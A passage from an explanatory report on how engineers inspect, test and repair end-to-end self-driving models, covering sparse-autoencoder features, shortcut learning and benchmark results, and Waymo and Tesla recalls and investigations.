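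The "car ahead" features affected the collision heads, more strongly for trajectories that would have hit the car, as they should. But one of these features, number 58, also affected the traffic-light head. Motzkus and Bernhard think the model has learned a shortcut, because a car close ahead often means there is an intersection or a traffic light. Such a shortcut could fail when the model's own car is first in the queue at a red light. The intervention shows that the feature influences the head, but the claim that this comes from the training data is an inference. GTRS scored 0.999 out of 1 for traffic-light compliance, so the shortcut caused little visible harm in these recordings, though they may contain few situations that would expose it.

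In iPAD, removing the image from the rear camera didn't change the features at all, and the researchers found no measurable gradient from the model's output back to that camera. They suspect that other models trained on NAVSIM may not use it either. Without this result, a carmaker might assume that a car with a rear camera takes account of traffic approaching from behind before it changes lanes. Engineers could have blanked the camera and checked only whether the chosen trajectory changed, but that test could miss a small influence on the scores, which the features and gradients help rule out.

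### Switching off three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS by setting three features to zero. The model's overall NAVSIM score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. The share of good results rose from 0.746 to 0.875 for staying on the drivable area and from 0.918 to 0.972 for avoiding collisions. Progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the car drove more cautiously.

The starting point of 0.496 is not the original model. Replacing a layer's activity with the autoencoder's approximation had already lowered the score from 0.524, so the improvement over the original is 0.069, not 0.096. Other autoencoders that they trained on GTRS provide a further comparison:

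| Version of GTRS | Features switched off | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | No autoencoder | 0.524 |
| 128 features, 32 active | None | 0.418 |
| 256 features, 64 active | None | 0.496 |
| 256 features, 64 active | Three | 0.593 |
| 1,024 features, 128 active | None | 0.552 |

All three autoencoders reproduced more than 98% of the variation in the layer's activity, yet their scores with no features switched off ranged from 0.418 to 0.552. The largest autoencoder scored 0.028 higher than the original model without any deliberate correction. GTRS therefore seems very sensitive to small disturbances at this layer, some of which happen to help. To show that the three features were special, the researchers would have to compare them with many random sets of three.

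Another doubt is that Motzkus and Bernhard don't name a separate set of scenes for choosing the features. They chose them from their analysis of how features affect the heads, and they report the new scores on the NAVSIM evaluation data. If they used the same scenes for both, some of the gain may come from features that happened to suit those scenes.

They also chose the features for their influence rather than their meaning. Feature 177 had a negative effect on several heads, and the other two were closely correlated with it. Nobody has established what any of the three represents. Switching them off would be closer to tuning than to repairing a fault whose cause is known, because an engineer would get a better score but couldn't say in which situations the car would now behave differently, or whether one of the features matters in a rare emergency.

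### Two studies from autumn 2026

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a planner with a single front camera and trained sparse autoencoders on it. Without labels, they found four groups of features, which indicated whether the car was going straight, left or right with 98.3% accuracy. Because the planner receives the intended direction as an input, this result shows only that the autoencoders preserved that information, not that they uncovered how the planner reasons.

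In their better test, they first edited images to turn a green light red, add a stop sign or add pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. They then increased those features without editing the image and checked whether braking changed in the expected direction. It did in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.17, so one explains only about 3% of the variation in the other. The features contain some causal information about braking, but far too little for an engineer to use a single feature to predict what the car will do.

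Gagvani and colleagues also used the features to help the planner choose between its candidate trajectories, which reduced its average error by 3.44%. The same correction using the layer's original numbers achieved 80% of that improvement, so most of the benefit came from adding a correction, not from making the representation sparse. All of these tests were open-loop.

In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three larger models that plan what to do and predict how a scene will develop. They checked features against a description of each image that recorded cars, roads, traffic lights and relations such as which car shares the planner's lane. This is more systematic than looking at the scenes that activate a feature most strongly, though software generated the descriptions, which may contain errors. They also prevented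 collisions in two simulated scenes by changing selected features. They chose both scenes from the data used to fit their method, so the result shows that such corrections are possible but not how often they would work.

On one of their datasets, their method reproduced an average of 67% of the variation in the models' activity, and a standard sparse autoencoder reproduced 59%. Both methods therefore miss a third or more of the variation in those layers, which could include a dangerous shortcut.

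Other researchers will find it hard to check much of this work. In November 2026, Tao and colleagues looked for public code from three earlier studies of this kind and could confirm it only for the study by Gagvani and colleagues. Motional has kept the weights of the planner behind CW-Net private.

### Whether a full account is a realistic goal

Critics of inspection can point out that even its practitioners don't expect to explain everything. Motzkus and Bernhard write that giving every feature a clear meaning is generally not feasible. Language-model researchers, who have far more experience with these methods, have lowered their ambitions too. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. A complete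 account has proved difficult, and the team does not yet consider its newer monitoring tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues (December 2025), describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems.

This is strong evidence against requiring a complete explanation before approving a driving model, but not against partial inspection, which both teams are still doing. Lindsey argues that partial inspection has become more urgent because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. The same could happen with vision-language-action models, whose trajectories already depend only loosely on their stated reasons.

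Cammarata takes a more optimistic view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In an older image network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% were. If that holds for driving models, engineers could study neurons directly instead of through an autoencoder, which loses part of the activity. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the evidence comes from image and language models. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, engineers would still have to work out how thousands of them combine to produce a trajectory.

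Features are easier to check in driving models than in language models, because developers can often establish what was on the road from maps, lidar and later frames. They can then test whether a supposed cyclist feature is active when there is a cyclist, whereas a supposed dishonesty feature in a chatbot is much harder to check. Developers can therefore realistically try to answer narrow questions now, such as whether any information about cyclists reaches the planner, though usually not why the model chose a particular trajectory.

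### Designing planners that people can read

Another response is to build planners that don't need this kind of investigation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Kenny and colleagues cite, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. An explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong about some decisions, which users may not be able to identify. Rudin also disputed that interpretable models have to be less accurate.

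That argument works best when the inputs already have meanings, such as a person's age and criminal record. A camera image consists of millions of brightness values, and nobody has written a short set of readable rules that turns them into good driving. Designers can still make the later steps readable, as CW-Net does, but the first step, turning pixels into concepts, will probably still require a large neural network.

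Mobileye prefers separate components partly for this reason. Its design for driverless cars uses one perception system with cameras and another with radar and lidar, so engineers can test each by itself and one can compensate when the other fails. The cyclist on Motional's track benefited from the same principle. But the calculation of one collision in 10 million applies only if the parts fail independently, and two systems can both miss the same pedestrian behind the same parked van. With a backup in place, engineers may also not notice for months that the main planner doesn't work, unless someone records how often the backup intervenes.

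Developers who want to keep an end-to-end model can make smaller changes. Motzkus and Bernhard found GTRS easier to analyse than iPAD because it predicts each part of the score separately. They also recommend predicting violations instead of compliance. The traffic-light head currently gives its highest score when there is no traffic light, so a high score could mean that the model detected a green light, that there was no light, or that the model missed a red one. A head that predicted violations would have to respond to evidence of a red light, and engineers could then look for the features that provide that evidence.

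## Does good behaviour show that the model has learned the right causes?

Two driving models can behave the same way in every test and still behave differently on the road. Suppose one stops for blocked lanes and the other stops for the traffic cones that mark them. If every blocked lane in the tests has cones, the tests can't tell the models apart. When a lorry breaks down in the lane and nobody has put out cones yet, only the first model stops. Nobody disputes that this can happen, but people disagree about whether a long run of passes makes it likely that a model responds to the blocked lane, or whether engineers need separate evidence of that before they predict what it will do somewhere new.

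### When a pass supports a prediction

If the test situations are a random sample of those the car will meet, engineers can predict its failure rate without knowing which cues it uses. If the car handles 3,000 such situations without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. This holds even for the model that stops for cones, because cones will mark blocked lanes as often on the road as they did in the tests.

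The guarantee weakens when conditions change. Let *p*(*x*) be how common a situation *x* was in the tests, *q*(*x*) how common it is in the new conditions, and *M* the largest value of *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). Then:

failure rate in the new conditions ≤ *M* × failure rate in the test conditions

If no situation is more than five times as common in a new city as in the tests, the failure rate there is below 0.5%. But if the new city has snow and the tests had none, *p* is zero for every snowy situation and the formula gives no limit. Any prediction about driving in snow then depends on an assumption about which cues the model uses.

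D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how much models with similar accuracy on ordinary tests can differ on other inputs. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

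This problem is called underspecification. Many models can fit the training data and pass the usual test equally well, and the data and test don't determine which one training produces. This differs from the case where relying on a wrong cue improves accuracy on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots, and every model trained on such data would tend to learn to use the marks. With underspecification, models from different training runs may rely on different cues, some right and some wrong. A carmaker that retrains its model could therefore get a version that passes all the old tests using different cues. The experiments did not include driving models, where the size of the effect may differ.

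### A model that brakes for its own brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example of a driving model learning the wrong cause. A network learns to drive by copying a person, and its camera image includes a dashboard indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the indicator is lit. It treats an effect of braking as its cause, an error called causal confusion.

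A network that brakes whenever the dashboard's brake indicator is lit does very well on recordings. Suppose a driver brakes once for a pedestrian, for three seconds during a minute of video at ten frames a second, and the indicator follows one frame late. The network is wrong in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, and right in the other 598. On the road, the same network never brakes, because the indicator lights up only after the network has braked. A network that can't see the dashboard has to respond to the pedestrian, so it drives better even though it has less information.

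The dashboard was only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In Pong, they printed the player's previous action on the screen as a number. A network given this number predicted an expert's recorded moves better than a network without it, but scored worse when it played. They also report results from an earlier experiment in the video game GTA V, where a driving network given its own past positions did better on recordings than one without them, but had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with wide variation between runs).

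Their remedy is to find the real causes by experiment. They describe the input as *n* separate quantities and train one network to act with any subset of them visible:

action = *f*(*X* ⊙ *G*, *G*)

*X* is the list of inputs, and *G* is a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs to keep and which to blank out. The researchers then run the network on different subsets of inputs, record its total reward each time, and use linear regression to estimate which inputs help. In the two control tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of attempts. In another version, an expert says what to do in the situations where the network's actions differ most between subsets. This also helped in the control tasks, but not in the Atari games.

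This method is difficult to apply to a car. A car relying on the wrong subset of inputs would crash, so the attempts have to take place in a simulator. A camera image also isn't a list of separate quantities, and the method did worse when the researchers deliberately mixed the inputs together. They tested it only in simple settings.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists later cases, such as cars that stop and never start again because stationary cars in the recordings usually stay still. According to the paper, each case has needed its own fix, and the one general remedy, asking an expert for the right action while the model drives, is expensive. Some researchers attribute the failures to the unfamiliar situations that a model's own mistakes lead it into, rather than to learning the wrong causes. The disagreement matters little for approval, because under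 either explanation the model would do well on recordings and badly when it drives.

### Scoring well without seeing the road

Similar behaviour can also score well on real benchmarks. Researchers long used nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives, for open-loop tests, and the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of it. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a small network that received no camera images, only the car's speed, acceleration and heading and a navigation command (together called the ego status). Its average error was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 0.46 for UniAD, which both used cameras as well as ego status.

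Blanking every camera image raised VAD's error only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, while halving the speed it received raised the error to 3.19 metres. Any good planner should respond to its own speed, because a car travelling at 5 metres per second will cover less ground in three seconds than one travelling at 10. The small effect of blanking the cameras is more worrying. VAD's planned paths did cross the kerb more often without the cameras, in 3.7% of cases instead of 2.5%, so it made some use of them.

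### Do current models still take shortcuts?

These findings led researchers to build harder benchmarks, and in 2026 a team at Bosch tested whether they had removed the problem. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, took the planner DrivoR and replaced its view of the current scene with stored camera features from earlier drives past the same spot. The altered planner could know that there was a crosswalk ahead, but not whether anyone was on it. RealEngine, in the last row, is a closed-loop simulator, and the test used scenes with extra road users inserted:

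| Test | Cameras | Memories only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM, second version | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| Bench2Drive, routes completed successfully | 30.5% | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| RealEngine, inserted road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |

All three versions also received data on the car's own motion, which explains much of the NAVSIM result. When the planner stopped correctly at a red light or crosswalk, the human driver had usually begun to brake before the test started, so the planner only had to keep braking. The recorded speed and acceleration play much the same role as the dashboard indicator.

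This experiment shows what NAVSIM rewards, but not what the ordinary DrivoR uses when it has cameras. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) tested the opposite case by training a vision-language-action model without its own motion as an input, which lowered its NAVSIM score by only 0.6 points, from 86.8 to 86.2. Since one planner scored almost as well without seeing the traffic and another without its own motion as an input, a good NAVSIM score can't show which of the two a model relies on.

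To find out whether a model has learned the right causes, researchers have to change one thing in the scene. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5 this way in simulated reconstructions of real drives, making the car ahead stop at a point it had actually driven through. In the 24 scenes where Alpamayo had to brake to avoid the car, it slowed by about 2 metres per second but still hit the car in 13. It had no collisions with the car ahead when that car kept driving.

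Alpamayo had detected the danger. In a separate test in the CARLA simulator, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal image features whether there was an obstacle in the lane. But removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned speed and distance about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did. Part of this reliance on recent motion is legitimate, as with VAD, so the collisions are stronger evidence. The collisions conflict with the Uber tests, in which the same model always stopped for a stationary car when it used its own text. But the Uber tests were a few runs in a different simulator, so the 24 varied scenes are a better guide.

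Ordinary tests rarely include this situation, because human drivers slow down long before they reach a stopped car. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of moments in nuScenes when a car was still approaching a stationary obstacle at speed. In the formula above, *p* is therefore close to zero for the situations in which the shortcut is dangerous.

Other shortcuts involve the surroundings. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, describe a planner that scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive but reacted to the cones around roadworks, not to the obstruction. When they moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved. When they removed the cones and left the large warning sign in the planner's path, it planned to drive straight into the sign. This planner isn't an end-to-end model, because it receives exact object positions from the simulator, but this also means that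 perception errors can't explain its behaviour.

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven models, most of which use cameras, on pairs of routes that differed in one respect. Every model's success rate fell on the changed routes, by 11.5% to 31.8% of its original value and by 22.8% on average. A rule-based planner with full information lost only 1.8%, so the changed routes were still solvable. TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar, scored 33 out of 100 at roadworks and zero when the main warning sign was removed. The four best models scored close to 100 at an ordinary obstacle and zero when a wall blocked the road. In most cases, the wall had a picture of a road printed on it.

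The models also passed some of these tests. When the tests changed something the models had to slow down for, such as by putting stickers on a stop sign or replacing a pedestrian with an animal, the four best models lost only about 7%. They stopped more reliably for deer than for pigs, perhaps because deer, like people, have long legs. They had evidently learned to respond to more than the exact objects in their training data, but had not learned to avoid everything solid.

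Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, looked for shortcuts in real recordings. They removed one detected object at a time from the internal list that the planner SparseDrive uses, and measured how far the planned path moved. On average, objects that could physically affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence as objects that couldn't. But in single frames an irrelevant object sometimes moved the path as much as a relevant one. Suppressing these irrelevant objects changed the usual open-loop scores by less than 0.1 metres, so those scores would not have revealed the problem. The method's weak point is that it defines "irrelevant" by a formula based on position, speed and type of object. A careful driver may have good reason to slow down for something that the formula rates as harmless.

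Together these studies are strong evidence that current research models still rely on shortcuts, and that a high benchmark score doesn't rule this out. Nearly all the failures occurred in simulators, so the studies provide little evidence about how often shortcuts cause crashes on real roads. They also don't cover the companies' production models.

### Licensing drivers without inspecting their brains

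The most familiar reply is that society already trusts drivers whose reasoning nobody has inspected. An examiner watches an applicant drive for about half an hour and issues a licence. According to this argument, if good behaviour is enough for a person, it should be enough for a network that has passed far more tests.

But the driving test supplies very little of the confidence people have in a new driver, and the rest comes from what the examiner already knows about people. Taken alone, ten miles without a crash shows with 95% confidence only that the applicant's crash rate is below 0.3 per mile. That limit is more than 70,000 times the rate of about four per million miles that the IIHS researchers found for human drivers in Waymo's cities.

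The examiner knows how earlier applicants went on to drive. Hundreds of millions of people have passed similar tests, and insurers know roughly how often they crash at each age. New drivers differ from one another, but within a familiar range. A new network has no such population. The systems most like it are its own earlier versions, and the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues suggest that even networks trained in the same way can behave differently in new conditions.

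Applicants have also spent about 16 years or more among solid objects before taking the test. Examiners can assume they know that barriers are solid, so no examiner checks whether they would still avoid a barrier if the cones were gone. *Fail2Drive* shows that we can't assume this of a network. People also have their own safety at stake, and a person with a dangerous misconception drives only one car, while a faulty network may drive a whole fleet.

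Human drivers also rely on shortcuts. For example, drivers who look for cars at a junction sometimes fail to notice a motorcycle. But road authorities and insurers have had decades to adapt safety campaigns, road design and premiums to such mistakes.

The comparison becomes fairer as a network accumulates a driving record. Waymo's 271 million miles are much better evidence than any driving test, and on the streets where its cars already drive, they can replace the examiner's background knowledge. The licensing argument is therefore reasonable for an established fleet in familiar conditions but poor for a new one, and it becomes somewhat weaker whenever retraining changes the model.

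### Testing for shortcuts and training them away

A better reply is that behavioural tests can expose a shortcut. The test that removed the cones did not require looking inside the planner, and testing a specific cue this way is more convincing than any number of passes on ordinary tests. As with metamorphic tests, though, somebody has to think of the cue first.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives this reply some theoretical support. It proves that an agent that does nearly as well as possible after each of a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Good behaviour can therefore show that a model has learned the right causes if the behaviour stays good under enough deliberate changes. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that has passed only ordinary tests, and no developer can make every relevant change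 to a city street.

Developers can also try to remove shortcuts in training. A model that brakes only when its own indicator is lit does well when copying recordings, but crashes once it has to drive. Closed-loop training has the model drive and penalises those crashes. *RAD* (2025) used reinforcement learning in 3D reconstructions of real drives, and reports a collision rate one third that of models trained only to imitate people. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a report from the Chinese carmaker, also describes fewer collisions after closed-loop training.

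A lower collision rate doesn't show that a model has stopped using a particular shortcut, because more cautious driving could also lower the rate. Closed-loop training penalises only the shortcuts that fail in the simulator. If every blocked lane in the simulator has cones, a model can keep stopping for the cones rather than the blockage. A model can also learn new shortcuts during this training, as the one in *ARGUS* did when it trained among cars that never react.

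Withholding the suspicious input doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Cercola and colleagues also tested VaVAM, a model that doesn't receive its own speed, and in closed-loop driving it collided in the same scenes as Alpamayo and just as often. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the network processes the scene and the car's motion separately before combining them, so that the motion data can't dominate the images early on.

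### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The two sides predict different results when models that have passed the same tests face changes that nobody trained them for. If passing is good evidence that a model has learned the right causes, the models should cope about equally well; otherwise, their performance should differ.

A developer could train ten copies of a driving model that differ only in their random seed, and keep those that do equally well on the usual tests. An outside team would then run these copies in closed loop on pairs of scenes it had kept secret. In half the pairs, the team would remove the reason for an action but leave the things that usually accompany it, for example by clearing a blocked lane but leaving the cones at the roadside. In the other half, it would remove the cones and leave the lane blocked. D'Amour and colleagues have done the first part with image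 classifiers, and Gerstenecker and colleagues have done a version of the second with driving models.

If the copies responded to the blocked lane almost every time, with or without cones, the case for relying on behaviour would be much stronger. If a copy handled 300 random pairs without a failure, the team could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of such pairs. If some copies stopped for the lane and others for the cones, the usual tests would not have distinguished a safe model from a dangerous one. The *Fail2Drive* results make this second outcome more likely for today's research models.

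The result would apply only to the kinds of change on the team's list, but partial inspection could help to extend it. For example, a "car ahead" feature affected the traffic-light score in GTRS, so the team could test a pair of scenes at the same red light, one with a car waiting in front and one with an empty lane.

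## Can people predict, diagnose and repair failures from outside?

People who deal with failures on real roads can rarely run controlled experiments. A passenger has a few seconds and perhaps a sentence on a screen. An investigator has video and logs, and an engineer has to change something before the next software release. Researchers have mostly studied how explanations affect drivers and passengers. The best public evidence on diagnosis and repair is in the recall reports that Waymo filed in 2025 and 2026.

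### Trust and prediction

Explanations often make people trust an automated car more. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) put 32 people in a driving simulator, in a car that explained its action beforehand, explained it afterwards, asked the driver to approve it, or gave no explanation. Trust was higher when the explanation came beforehand, but anxiety and mental workload did not differ. Explanations did not always raise trust in the earlier experiments that the paper reviews.

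Trust ratings don't measure whether people can predict what the car will do next. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) used an online experiment with 340 participants to compare explanations of what the car had detected, what the situation meant and what would happen next. According to the paper, good explanations helped drivers assess the car's behaviour accurately. But participants reported the most trust when they learned what the situation meant rather than what would happen next.

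People can also feel safe without learning anything that would help them spot a mistake. In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), 39 people in a virtual-reality simulator heard either vague explanations or ones specific enough to expose the car's errors. Both kinds affected how safe people felt similarly, but only the specific ones affected their wish to take over. A company that mainly wants calm passengers would have a reason to choose the vague ones.

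Wrong explanations lower trust. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people simulated drives with the same driving but explanations of varying accuracy. The average rating for confidence in the car's driving was 5.16 with accurate explanations, 3.68 with a low level of error and 2.84 with a high level, according to *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a thesis that includes the study.

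People can reasonably judge the driving by the explanation if both depend on the same reading of the scene. But in a model like ORION, whose stated decision hardly affects its trajectory, a wrong or convincing explanation is only weak evidence of how well the model drives. A developer could then make passengers more confident in the driving by improving only the explanations.

The study of CW-Net, the planner with a readable last step, is unusual because participants had to predict what the car would do. CW-Net's display helped them less with these predictions than with questions about why the car acted as it did. Telling people how uncertain a system is may also help, since research reviewed in *When2Talk* (2026) suggests that they then judge its abilities more accurately.

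### Whether an explanation arrives in time

In 2023 Kim and colleagues tested explanations on a real road, with an experimenter standing in for the automated system. According to the summary in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), users preferred explanations in critical and risky traffic to a constant stream of information. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of how necessary an explanation was for 1,103 video clips. They also found that people want explanations in near-crashes and emergencies.

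People have the least time to use an explanation at those moments. At 150 words a minute, a ten-word sentence takes four seconds to hear. In the Japanese carmakers' example of a cut-in, the automated car is 25 metres behind the other car and travelling 30 km/h faster. If neither car changed speed, they would collide after three seconds, before the sentence ended.

A warning tone is faster than an explanation but doesn't give the reason. Starting explanations earlier means giving more of them, and Koo and colleagues found that a continuous stream can overload drivers who still have to supervise the car.

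Explanations are more useful for decisions that can wait, such as whether to use the system in heavy rain. The safety driver in the CW-Net tests used the display this way when choosing the speed at which to switch on self-driving near a cyclist. A robotaxi passenger, by contrast, can do little more than end the ride.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Engineers need explanations that help experts adjust a model, which the review *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) calls technical-centric. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how much engineers can do with logs and intermediate outputs.

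American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began driving on too early after slowing or stopping for such buses. Waymo explained why in a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that keeps cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes determined that a waiting car was in the bus's way and moved the car on.

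Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, after noticing that cars were passing stopped buses more often. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software gives priority to staying stopped while the bus's lights are flashing or its stop arm is out.

This diagnosis identifies a mechanism and the release that triggered it, and nobody had to work out what individual neurons do. But Waymo's system is only partly end-to-end for this purpose. Waymo trains it as a whole but keeps intermediate outputs, so engineers could look at what the software had predicted about the bus. The filing does not specify which of the parts involved were learned and which programmers wrote.

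The regulator also relied on this structure. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and the predicted trajectories of other road users. It also asked for a brief explanation of each decision, with further views of perception or planning where the video did not make the behaviour clear. A developer whose model outputs only steering and acceleration would have no predicted trajectories to provide.

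Checking the fix was harder than finding the cause. Austin's school district reported 19 violations. Five came after Waymo reassured the district about its software updates in a letter of 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, so those five don't prove that it failed. But Education Week (2026) reported that by late January the district had counted 23 violations and said they had continued after the December recall.

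One of the later cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January in Austin, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

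On the bus's camera, this incident would look much like the violations of the previous autumn. Retraining the driving model to stop for school buses would not have prevented it, because the car had already stopped. Investigators could tell the difference only because they had the record of the exchange with the remote assistant.

Outsiders can calculate how long they need to judge such a fix. Waymo linked 12 citations to the original fault over 51 days, or about one every four days. If that rate would otherwise have continued, 13 days without a citation would have been enough for 95% confidence that it had fallen. Showing with the same confidence that it had fallen by at least 90% would take about 127 days without a citation. Days when schools are closed don't count.

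In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the remedy had worked. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the incidents. Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

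### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also kept entering freeway lanes closed for construction, despite several attempts to prevent this. The first two rows of this table come from Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The other two come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

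| Dates in 2026 | Cars that entered closures | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Limits on freeway driving until it had better information about closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Further limits on freeway driving, then a software update from 16 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Another software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | No freeway trips anywhere, and a recall with no other remedy yet |

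The cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs that they did not recognise, while those in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributed the Bay Area entries to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first fault differs from the second in that the car has recognised the closure but enters it anyway to get away from something else.

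The filing doesn't state which fault caused each of the Bay Area entries, and the June update addressed both. It improved recognition, gave construction zones more weight and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also expanded the help remote assistants could give. Even if the entries had stopped for good, it would still have been unclear which change was responsible.

When a car drives into a lane closed by cones, it may have failed to recognise the closure or given it too little weight. If the system has a readable connection between perception and planning, engineers can find out which by replaying the approach in simulation and telling the planner directly that the lane is closed. If the car then stays out, the fault was in recognition. If it still drives in, the fault was in its priorities. A single network that goes from pixels to steering has no obvious place to enter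 that information. Engineers can make the cones larger or add a sign, but if the car then stays out, they can't tell whether the change helped it recognise the closure or made it give the closure more weight.

### Tesla and the limits of a log

Tesla's driving software is much closer to a pure end-to-end model, but ordinary vehicle logs can still settle some questions about it. In June 2026, a Tesla ran into a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reported that federal investigators found the driver had pressed the accelerator to the floor. The pedal record gave investigators evidence that the software wasn't to blame, without their having to know how the network works.

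If the pedal record had pointed to the software, investigators would have had to explain the network's decision. They face that problem in NHTSA's investigation of about 2.88 million Teslas, opened in October 2025. According to a Xinhua report in Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the investigation began with 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla using the software entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that the software had not recognised traffic lights correctly.

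Footage can show that a car ran a red light. The network may have failed to detect the light, responded to the one for the next lane or followed the car in front. Tesla can prompt the network to output the traffic lights it detects, which would help narrow down the cause. If that output was wrong, poor recognition is the likely cause. If it was right, the information was somewhere in the network but did not stop the car, and the engineers still don't know why.

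NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition, opened in October 2026, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The file lists four reports and no crashes, and NHTSA has yet to decide whether to investigate. The three videos linked by the petitioner could show how fast a car was going, but not whether it sped because it missed the sign, had the wrong school hours or was keeping up with traffic.

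Behavioural tests could distinguish between these explanations. Testers could send the same car through the same zone with the sign covered and uncovered, during and outside school hours, and with and without traffic ahead. They would need Tesla's cooperation, though, because a member of the public can't tell a robotaxi to repeat a drive under controlled conditions.

### Repair by retraining

When engineers can't find the part that failed, they usually repair the model through its training data. They search the fleet's recordings for situations like the failure, add examples of the correct behaviour and train the model further. Then they replay the original failure, as Tesla did with the clip of the person walking a dog, and run a large set of older tests, called regression tests, to check that nothing else has got worse. If the new version passes, the company installs it on a few cars first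 and then on the rest.

Retraining a model on recordings similar to a failure can work without anyone knowing the cause, but engineers still have to decide which recordings are similar. If a car passed a stopped school bus, they might collect every clip of a car doing the same. Some of those clips would show the model failing to predict what the bus would do, and others would show a remote assistant's mistake, which training the model can't correct. The engineers should also include clips of parked buses with their lights off, because otherwise the new model may learn to stop for anything large and yellow.

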